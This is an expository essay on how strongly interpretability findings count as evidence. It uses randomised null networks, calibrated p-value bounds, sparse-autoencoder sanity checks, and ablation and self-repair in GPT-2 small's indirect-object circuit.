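They argue that confirmation theorists have ruled out even this use by insisting that old evidence should count. An experiment whose outcome everyone already knows is not worth running, so a measure of an experiment's value should score old evidence at zero. That is a good reason not to expect the same calculation to serve for planning experiments and for assessing past ones. The same formula can still do both, if planners use the probabilities as they stand today and people assessing a published finding use the probabilities as they stood without it.

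## Probes and feature detectors that succeed on untrained networks

Interpretability papers rarely measure P(E given not-H), the probability of getting the same finding if the hypothesis is false. Researchers can estimate it with null networks, which lack the hypothesized mechanism, usually because their weights are random. Probes and automated feature detectors often produce the same finding in null networks.

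*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

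The paper produces a similar result with a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT. It correlates components of the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews with whether each review is positive, and some correlations pass the usual significance threshold. A correction for multiple tests would remove these, but it doesn't help when a probe performs far better than chance on a trained network and equally well on an untrained one.

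### Three probing experiments

The paper's remedy is a test against randomised networks. The researcher scores the trained network, for example by probe accuracy, then randomises the weights many times and trains a new probe on each randomised copy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (1 + number of null networks)

If three of 100 null networks match the trained network, adding 1 to both counts gives a p of 4/101, or about 0.04. If none match, p is 1/101, or about 0.0099, the lowest value possible with 100 null networks. This adjustment ensures that if the trained network is no different from the null networks, p will be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time, however many null networks there are.

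*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks, each with 100 randomised networks. All scores come from ten-fold cross-validation, in which the probe is trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the remaining tenth, once for each tenth.

An experiment with 1,000 sentences uses a linear probe on BERT's activations, averaged over the text, to predict whether a film review is positive. The probe beats random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained network. But its results are not statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the randomised networks at any layer, although its advantage over them grows in the later layers.

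This is probably because a random network still gives each word a consistent vector. The average of these vectors over a review therefore depends on which words the review contains, and a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews.

The part-of-speech probe labels each word in 500 sentences as a noun, verb and so on. Its accuracy in trained BERT peaks in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only those layers significantly outperform the randomised networks, and by much less than they outperform always guessing the most common label. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and remains after passing through random layers.

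The last experiment repeats a well-known test for an internal "world model" on Pythia-160m, a small open language model. A ridge probe predicts the latitude and longitude of named places. Here, the null networks keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the transformer blocks.

A probe on the embeddings alone explains about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. This falls to about 38% at the last layer when the blocks are randomised, but rises slightly when they are trained. By the final layers, the trained network is well ahead of the null networks, with a standardised distance (Z) of about 25. The trained blocks therefore make geography easier for a probe to read from the activations, but most of what it reads is already in the embeddings.

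The sentiment result is some evidence against the claim that training made sentiment easier to read. The strength of that evidence depends on the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. With an assumed power of 0.5, a p-value above 0.05 has probability 0.5 if the claim is true and about 0.95 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.53, which would lower the claim's probability from a prior of 0.5 to about 0.34. With an assumed power of 0.9, the claim's probability would fall to about 0.10.

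### Earlier controls for probes

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, in which every word gets an arbitrary label and the researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and recommended probes with high selectivity.

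Control tasks and null networks test different alternative explanations for a probe's success, so a probe could pass one test and fail the other. A control task replaces the labels but keeps the trained network, which tests whether the probe is powerful enough to learn the labels on its own. Probing a null network with the original labels tests whether the inputs and architecture already supply the information.

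Control tasks and null networks make a claim about the presence of information more precise, but neither shows that the network uses that information. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, tries to test use by removing a property from the activations and measuring whether the network's predictions change.

### The null network determines the hypothesis

"The probe works because the network learned something" has several possible meanings, and each needs its own comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds of null and recommends that researchers report which one they chose. For a probe, they correspond roughly to these hypotheses:

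| What the null changes | What a better score on the trained network supports |
|---|---|
| Shuffles the labels | The activations contain information about the label |
| Randomises all the weights | Training made the information easier to read |
| Randomises the blocks but keeps the embeddings | The blocks add something to the embeddings |
| Randomises one block | That block contributes |
| Uses a partly trained version | Later training contributes |

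The choice of which weights to randomise matters a great deal in the places experiment. Its null networks keep the trained embeddings, so the result concerns what the blocks add. Randomising the embeddings too would test a broader hypothesis, since they also came from training, and would probably show a larger advantage for the trained network.

Some nulls are too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies small networks trained to solve the equations of physics, and looks for physical concepts that vary over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across space and time destroys its smoothness, but the activations of almost any network vary smoothly, so every concept passed this test easily, with Z above 5.

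*PhysSAE* uses five untrained networks and networks trained on different equations as controls, and requires a score above the 95th percentile of the controls' scores. The networks trained on other equations are a particularly good control because they have structure that comes from training, but not from training on the equation in question.

We can calculate how much the comparison matters. Let E be "a probe correctly classifies at least 70% of held-out reviews", and let H be "training made sentiment easier to read". Assume E has probability 0.95 if H is true. One rival hypothesis is that the activations contain no information about sentiment, so the probe can only guess. Another is that even an untrained network would have passed on enough information about the words for a probe to reach 70%.

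| Rival hypothesis | P(E given the rival) | Likelihood ratio | Posterior of H | D | Posterior ÷ prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe can only guess | 0.001 | 950 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| An untrained network would do as well | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

*Each row compares H with one rival and gives each a prior of 0.5. The priors and likelihoods are assumptions for illustration, and the other columns follow from them.*

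On all three measures, the accuracy is very strong evidence against guessing but almost none against the other rival hypothesis. In practice, not-H includes both. Few people would have expected BERT's activations to contain nothing related to sentiment, so suppose guessing accounts for only 5% of the probability of not-H. The likelihood ratio for H against not-H is then about 1.1, so comparing a probe only with chance gives little support for H.

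Redefining the finding as a comparison with randomised networks can make it stronger evidence that training mattered. If training made no difference, the probability that the trained network beats all 100 randomised networks would be only 1/101, whereas an accuracy of at least 70% could be almost certain.

### Why a p-value is not a likelihood ratio

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.0099 doesn't mean the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis H, because it doesn't depend on how probable the result would be if H were true, and it includes results more extreme than the one that occurred.

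Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, illustrate this with a simulated series of drug trials in which half the drugs have no effect. Among trials with a p-value very close to 0.05, at least 23% involve useless drugs, and the share is typically close to half. Among those very close to 0.01, it is at least 7% and typically about 15%. A p-value near 0.05 is uncommon for useless drugs, but also fairly uncommon for effective ones. Very effective drugs usually produce much smaller p-values, so they can produce one near 0.05 even less often than useless drugs do.

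They derive a limit on how strongly a p-value can support H. If the null hypothesis is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1 throughout. If H is true, small values should be more common. A simple family of densities with this property is

density of p given H = a × p^(a − 1), with a between 0 and 1

Since the density under the null is 1, this expression is also the likelihood ratio in favour of H. Nobody knows the right value of a, but calculus gives the one most favourable to H, which is a = 1 ÷ ln(1/p). Substituting it gives

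largest likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ [e × p × ln(1/p)], for p below 1/e (about 0.37)

With 100 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, and the formula gives a maximum of about 8 to 1. That would raise the probability of H from 0.5 to at most 0.89, or from 0.1 to at most 0.47. With 20 null networks, the maximum is about 2.5 to 1, even though the result is significant at the conventional 0.05 level.

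| Null networks | Smallest p-value | Bound if p is exactly this value | Bound for "beat every null network" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 2.5 | 21 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 8 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 53 | 1,001 |

*All values are calculated. The third column uses the formula above, and the last assumes that H makes the finding certain.*

The last column is needed because the smallest p-value from a randomised-network test, unlike an ordinary p-value, doesn't reflect how far ahead the trained network is. With 100 null networks, it is 0.0099 whether the trained network barely beats the best of them or is far ahead of them all. If the trained network is no different from the null networks, it has a 1/101 chance of beating all 100. If H is true, its chance of beating all 100 is the test's power, which can be as high as 1. The likelihood ratio for this finding is therefore 101 times the power.

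Sellke and colleagues also stress the distinction between an exact p-value and one known only to fall below a threshold. In their simulation, trials of useless drugs could make up as little as 4.8% of those with a p-value below 0.05, but made up at least 23% of those with a p-value very close to 0.05. The 8 to 1 limit therefore applies if one treats 0.0099 as an exact p-value, which is a cautious reading when a paper reports nothing else. Claiming stronger evidence requires an estimate of the test's power or a report of how far the trained network outscored the untrained ones.

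### Assumptions behind the bound

The formula also depends on how p-values behave when H is true, though they don't have to follow the simple family above. Sellke and colleagues show that the same limit holds for any distribution concentrated near zero such that −ln(p) has a decreasing hazard rate. It follows that the smaller the threshold a p-value has already fallen below, the more likely it is to fall below half that threshold too.

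This condition is reasonable but not guaranteed. *On the Interpretation of P-Values* (Sellke, 2017) finds that the formula works well for many standard tests. It also suggests three quarters of the maximum as a good rough estimate of the actual likelihood ratio when H would typically produce p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. By that estimate, p = 0.0099 would give a likelihood ratio of about 6 to 1. But for a t-test with only three degrees of freedom, which means a very small sample, some plausible assumptions give a likelihood ratio more than 2.5 times the supposed maximum at p = 0.001.

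Sellke also describes how the bound could fail if researchers formally test only hypotheses that looked promising in preliminary data, then leave that data out of the analysis. The true hypotheses among these would tend to have effects of similar, moderate size, which can make moderately small p-values unusually common among them. Interpretability researchers often explore many layers and components before choosing which to test, so their results could follow this pattern.

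Other assumptions about H give a different limit. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) compares the formula with an alternative from Leonhard Held and Manuela Ott, which uses another family of distributions. At p = 0.05, the maximum is 2.45 to 1 under the assumptions of Sellke and colleagues and 7.55 to 1 under Held and Ott's. At p = 0.0099, Held and Ott's formula gives about 37 to 1, so the figure of 8 to 1 is a useful guide but not a limit on every experiment.

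A p-value applies only to the null hypothesis that the researcher tested. If the null networks leave out a plausible rival explanation, the likelihood ratio for H against not-H as a whole could be far lower than the formula gives.

### Distance from the null

A trained network that has beaten every null network can't rank any higher, but its distance from them can still add evidence. In the places experiment, the trained network's final layers had a Z of about 25. If Z is the distance from the null networks' average in standard deviations, that lead is clearly stronger evidence than narrowly beating the best of 100 null networks, although p is 0.0099 in both cases.

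How much stronger depends on what one assumes about the tail of the null distribution. For a normal distribution, Sellke discusses an upper limit that grows very quickly with distance:

largest likelihood ratio = e^(Z²/2) ÷ (Z × √e)

This gives about 6.5 at a Z of 2.58 and about 33,000 at a Z of 5. At a Z of 25 it exceeds 10^130, but that figure shouldn't be taken literally, because 100 networks provide almost no information about events that rare.

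Cantelli's inequality allows a more cautious calculation because it makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. The probability of a value at least Z standard deviations above the mean is at most 1 ÷ (1 + Z²), which is 1/626 for a Z of 25. If we assume that H would produce a distance that large with probability 0.5, the likelihood ratio is at least 313. This calculation treats the mean and standard deviation as known, although they are estimated from 100 networks, but it shows why papers should report the null scores as well as the p-value.

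The evidence is very strong that Pythia's blocks make geographic information easier to read out than it is from the embeddings, but the improvement is slight.

### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher must choose a property before training a probe, but can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to search for properties without specifying them in advance. The main motivation for SAEs is the superposition hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time.

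An SAE is a small network that tries to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

activation ≈ z₁ × direction₁ + z₂ × direction₂ + … + a constant

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) calculates a vector of values z, most of which are zero for any given token, and the decoder stores a direction for each value. Researchers call each entry of z a latent. Training minimises reconstruction error while limiting how many latents are active at once, with either a penalty or a fixed quota. An SAE for a layer with 2,304 dimensions might have 73,728 latents, of which 160 are active on a typical token.

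Nobody can inspect that many latents by hand, so researchers have a language model read passages that activate a latent and write a description, such as "words about deadlines". A model then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in other passages. If the predictions are accurate, the latent gets a high interpretability score, and researchers often treat a high average score as evidence that the SAE has found features the network learned.

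Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this inference on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted SAEs to the trained models and to three kinds of untrained network. One was the model before its first training step. The other two had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, though one of them kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector for each token every time it appeared, which removes any consistent link between words and activations.

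Llama 3.1 70B described 100 sampled latents from each SAE and judged whether marked tokens matched the descriptions. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the average scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. The scores distinguished trained from randomised networks better in the smallest models. An earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

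The descriptions of latents in random networks may well be accurate. If a latent is active on the word "Tuesday" and the description is "the word Tuesday", the description is correct and its high score is justified. But the latent reflects the word's vector, and the network needn't have learned anything about days of the week. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve or strengthen. They demonstrate both possibilities in toy models but don't settle which explains the main result.

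Heap and colleagues did find a difference in what the latents responded to. In randomised networks, a latent's activity was usually concentrated on one or a few tokens. In trained networks, it spread over more kinds of token in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. The researchers therefore conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found something learned in a trained transformer, not that SAEs find nothing learned there.

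### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A different comparison uses a trained language model but randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested three versions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each latent, although the activation threshold can change. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

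The best random baselines came close to fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and their sparse probing accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.72. Sparse probing measures how well one latent, or a few, can identify a concept such as a text's language. On causal editing, the baseline scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs scored 0.72. This test swaps latent values to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts about Paris stay the same.

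These headline figures come from different baselines, and no single random SAE matched the trained one on everything. The results for one common design, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B were:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
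| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

*All values are measurements from Korznikov and colleagues, averaged over three training runs. The frozen decoder is the version whose random directions follow the covariance of real activations.*

Across three layers in two language models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training the whole SAE therefore usually helps, but often by surprisingly little.

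Measurement noise makes the smallest gaps harder to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran standard evaluations five times on one fixed SAE, also from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For a difference between two single-run scores to be reliable, it had to be at least 0.035 on single-latent probing or 0.016 on interpretability. The 0.03 gap in probing could therefore be noise. The 0.03 gap in interpretability is probably real, although the two studies didn't score interpretability in exactly the same way. Chanin also found that two other common scores could fall as an SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE was better.

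The soft-frozen decoder is not fully random, because each direction can turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point (a cosine similarity of 0.8). A direction that started at right angles to a real feature could therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas a random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically have about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction can almost never move far enough to match a given feature exactly, but this doesn't rule out substantial partial alignment.

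Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the maximum possible alignment in this example to about 0.31. This change lowered the causal editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the single-latent probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64, so partial alignment probably doesn't explain most of the baseline's success.

Some of the success on untrained networks probably comes from the number of candidates searched. Sparse probing picks the latent most closely associated with a concept from tens of thousands, and some will be associated with it by chance, as happened with voxels in the dead salmon fMRI study.

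Korznikov and colleagues also built synthetic activations from 3,200 known features. When feature frequencies varied realistically, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. In this test, SAEs could therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the underlying features.

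### Average scores are not false-positive rates

The 0.90 and the baseline 0.87 measure how well descriptions predict activity, averaged over many latents. So 0.87 is not an 87% false-positive rate, and 0.90 divided by 0.87 is not a likelihood ratio. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires the probability of a particular finding, such as "this latent scored at least 0.885".

Suppose scores for genuine features and random latents are both normally distributed, with means of 0.90 and 0.87. The value of the finding depends on how widely the scores vary as well as on their averages.

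| Standard deviation of scores | P(at least 0.885 given a genuine feature) | P(at least 0.885 given a random latent) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 14 |
| 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.8 |

*The distributions are assumptions for illustration, with means borrowed from the measured averages. The other values follow from them.*

Korznikov and colleagues report one figure that can serve as a false-positive rate. Roughly 30% of latents from a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7 for interpretability. If the frozen-encoder latents are representative of latents that don't detect a learned feature, then P(E given not-H) is about 0.3, where H is the hypothesis that a latent detects a learned feature and E is a score above 0.7. Since P(E given H) cannot exceed 1, the likelihood ratio is at most about 3.3, which could raise a prior of 0.5 to no more than about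 0.77.

The soft-frozen version of the same SAE averaged 0.88. No score can exceed 1, so at least 60% of its latents scored above 0.7, and a score above 0.7 therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.7 against that baseline. For a stricter finding, such as a score above 0.95, the average is almost useless because the share of random latents that pass could be zero or more than 80%.

A proper estimate would need the full distribution of individual latents' scores in two groups. The null group could come from randomised networks if the hypothesis is that the language model learned the feature, or from random SAEs if the hypothesis is that the SAE found it. The other group must contain latents known to track learned features. Latents from an ordinary trained SAE are unsuitable because an unknown share of them may be spurious, and that share affects both how many true findings a method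 produces and how to interpret its average score. Synthetic activations and networks with planted features can provide known cases, but it is uncertain how well the results carry over to ordinary language models.

Researchers could also require both that the description predicts the latent's activations well and that the latent responds to many different tokens. This combination should have a lower false-positive rate than a high score alone, because latents in randomised networks mostly respond to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues' comparison suggests that the stricter requirement would help in later layers, but how strongly meeting it would count as evidence depends on how many individual latents in each group met both conditions.

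## Removing attention heads from the indirect-object circuit

Null networks reveal false positives, but ablation can also produce false negatives, because removing a component that matters sometimes changes almost nothing. The best-documented example comes from a task called indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts of this kind, built from 15 templates. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name on 99.3% of the prompts, and the average logit difference across all prompts was 3.56.

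"Interpretability in the Wild" proposes that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. It attributes this algorithm mainly to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which it sorts into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
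| Induction | 4 | Use that copy to detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name-mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

*The classes, counts and roles are those of Wang and colleagues.*

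### Tracing the circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They ran the model on a prompt and replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let this change reach the logits directly or through MLPs, but held every other attention head at its original output. Patching the name movers lowered the logit difference, and patching the negative name movers raised it.

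The researchers then searched for heads that affect where the name-mover heads attend, and found the S-inhibition heads. They repeated the search for heads that feed into the S-inhibition heads and found the duplicate-token and induction heads. They searched one step further back and found the previous-token heads.

Further experiments tested the proposed roles. To check whether the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues simulated each of them attending only to a given name. The name then appeared among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about the position of the first "John" and one about the name itself. By patching in outputs with altered signals, they obtained an approximate formula:

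logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when it refers to an unrelated name. The formula's average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. This fit is much more specific evidence about a head's role than a drop in performance when the head is ablated. The evidence for the duplicate-token and induction heads was weaker, and Wang and colleagues listed several checks that they hadn't had time to run.

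### The original tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit against three criteria.

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should perform as well as the full network. With everything outside it ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the original.
- **Completeness:** removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network should leave both with similar scores. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a search for bad cases found sets that left a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.
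- **Minimality:** every head should make a difference, at least once certain other heads are gone. The smallest effect was about 1% of the original logit difference.

The faithfulness figure is weak evidence that the circuit is complete. A simpler 13-head version that left out the backup and negative heads, among others, came within 0.1 of the full network's score. An incomplete circuit can therefore score at least as well as the full 26-head circuit, so P(E given not-H) is high.

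The minimality score ignores the direction of the effect, so a head can pass the test even if the circuit does better without it. After two of the name movers were removed, removing the third raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and that head still passed.

The proposed algorithm also predicts that repeating the correct name should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Inserting the same sentence about John gave an error rate of only 0.4%. This supports the claim that the model detects repeated names, but we would expect the same errors whichever heads detected them, so the result provides little evidence about which heads are involved.

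*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) later showed that the circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues had defined the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but measured its faithfulness by ablating whole heads. Their 87% score therefore depends on their procedure as well as on the circuit.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though removing them should have ruined the model's performance if these heads write the answer. They ran path patching again on the damaged model and found that other heads now contributed to the right answer. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, using a somewhat arbitrary cutoff of a 2% effect. The negative name movers also pushed less strongly against the right answer, and one of them began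 to contribute to it.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by 0.28. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

This behaviour, called self-repair, also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they ablated middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues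 had suggested dropout as the cause of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the right answer's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, meaning what the head itself adds to that logit:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

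Some of this repair comes from normalization rather than from another component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division makes the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they regarded the figure as a rough guide.

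A later component may also have been opposing the head before it was removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this existing opposition explains self-repair in general. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted their account. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly reverse each other during normal operation in five of seven model families, although GPT-2 was not one of the five.

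Both processes may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from the language model Pythia-410M one at a time. The contribution from backup heads grew while the opposition from other heads fell almost to zero.

The meaning of a small drop depends on its cause. If a later component normally cancels 70% of a head's output, the head's net effect is small, and the ablation measured it correctly. But if a dormant backup replaced the head, the head may have produced the whole effect in the intact network, and the ablation did not detect this. A null result can therefore be strong evidence against the hypothesis that the head is necessary, but weak evidence against the hypothesis that it performs the function in the intact network.

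### Why a drop counts for more than no drop

Let H be the hypothesis that a head contributes to the task in the intact network. Assume ablating the head produces a clear drop in performance with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.05 if it is false. A clear drop then favours H by 0.6 ÷ 0.05, or 12 to 1, while the absence of a clear drop counts against H by only 0.95 ÷ 0.4, or about 2.4 to 1.

Self-repair could easily create this asymmetry by lowering ablation's detection rate. If ablation detected 95% of the heads that matter, with the same 5% false-positive rate, a drop would favour H by 19 to 1 and no drop would count against it by 19 to 1. At a 60% detection rate, a drop would still favour H by 12 to 1, but no drop would count against it by only 2.4 to 1.

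The asymmetry looks different under the three measures. The table uses priors of 0.1, which one might assign to a randomly chosen head, and 0.9, which one might assign to a head already supported by good evidence.

| Prior | Result | Posterior | D | Posterior ÷ prior | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Drop | 0.57 | +0.47 | 5.7 | 12 |
| 0.10 | No drop | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
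| 0.90 | Drop | 0.99 | +0.09 | 1.10 | 12 |
| 0.90 | No drop | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

*The priors and the rates of 0.6 and 0.05 are assumptions for illustration, and the other values follow from them.*

On L, at either prior, a drop is nearly three times as strong as no drop, since log 12 is about 2.5 and log 2.4 is about 0.9. On D and R, a drop is stronger when the prior is 0.1, but no drop is slightly stronger when the prior is 0.9.

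D shows this reversal because the expected change in the probability of H before an experiment is zero, so the less likely outcome must produce the larger change. The chance of a drop is about 0.11 with a prior of 0.1 and about 0.55 with a prior of 0.9, so the less likely outcome is a drop at the lower prior and no drop at the higher one.

It is therefore fair to describe ablation, the method that L measures, as giving weak evidence when the result is null. But someone who was already confident that a head mattered should still take a null result seriously, because it lowers their probability that it does from 0.90 to 0.79.

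The asymmetry also depends on a low false-positive rate. If a method detected 95% of the heads that matter but also flagged 40% of those that don't, a positive result would favour H by only 2.4 to 1, while a negative result would count against it by 12 to 1. Ablation could have a higher false-positive rate if it often disrupted the network in ways unrelated to the head's role. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation partly because zero ablation gave noisy results.

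Gong and colleagues measured how badly single ablations miss backup heads. They scored every head in GPT-2 small except the three name movers and checked whether the eight known backups scored higher than the rest. They summarized this with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backup outscores a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time gave an AUC of 0.603. Their own method, which measures how much a head's ablation effect grows once the name movers are removed, gave 0.941.

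We can convert these figures to likelihood ratios by assuming that the scores in each group are normally distributed with equal spread, and setting a threshold that flags 5% of the other heads.

| Method | AUC | Backups flagged | Odds for "backup" if flagged | Odds against if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 10% | 2 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |
| Ablation with and without the name movers | 0.941 | 71% | 14 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |

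*The AUC values are measurements from Gong and colleagues. The other values are calculated from them using the assumed distributions and threshold, and the odds are likelihood ratios.*

On these assumptions, finding no effect from a single ablation provides almost no evidence that a head isn't a backup. The second row may be too favourable, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers and looking for heads that became more important. The new method was therefore used to find heads that a similar procedure had already selected.

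Backups are an extreme case, and Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair generally does less harm to the search for circuits. A researcher only has to decide whether a head belongs in the circuit, and a few heads usually matter far more than the rest. If a head's effect is ten times the threshold for inclusion, losing 70% of it still leaves three times the threshold. A head that starts at twice the threshold would fall below it and be missed. The assumed detection rate of 0.6 is best read as an average over heads that are easy to detect and others that are nearly invisible. More worryingly, McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components may be more likely to have backups.

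### Testing the circuit hypothesis

Ablating one head tests a small part of the proposed mechanism. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whole circuits, including the one for indirect objects. They used three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full network should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The indirect-object circuit did better on only 24%, outside the permitted range of 40–60%.
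- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the original network's. They were still related, with a p-value of 0.01.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. Some connections failed, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of them with little effect on faithfulness.

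The circuit failed all three tests, while two artificial circuits that a compiler had built into transformers passed all three. But in a more lenient comparison with 100 random circuits, the indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections.

Whether these results support "the circuit hypothesis" depends on how strong a claim that hypothesis makes. On a strict reading, the circuit is the whole mechanism and has no unnecessary parts. The independence test would wrongly reject a perfect circuit at most 5% of the time. If we assume that it rejects an imperfect one 90% of the time, a rejection counts against the strict reading by at least 18 to 1. That calculation uses only the fact that p is below 0.05. For an exact p-value of 0.01, the formula from Sellke, Bayarri and Berger gives a more cautious maximum of about 8 to 1.

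The failures are much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that these heads account for most of the model's behavior on these prompts. A circuit that accounted for 90% of that behavior would probably fail the strict tests too. All four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers failed the equivalence test, including the small induction circuit that passed the other two tests.

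A pass on a strict test is also hard to interpret, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often imperfect circuits pass. If half of imperfect circuits and 95% of perfect ones passed the independence test, a pass would favour the hypothesis that the circuit is perfect by only 1.9 to 1.

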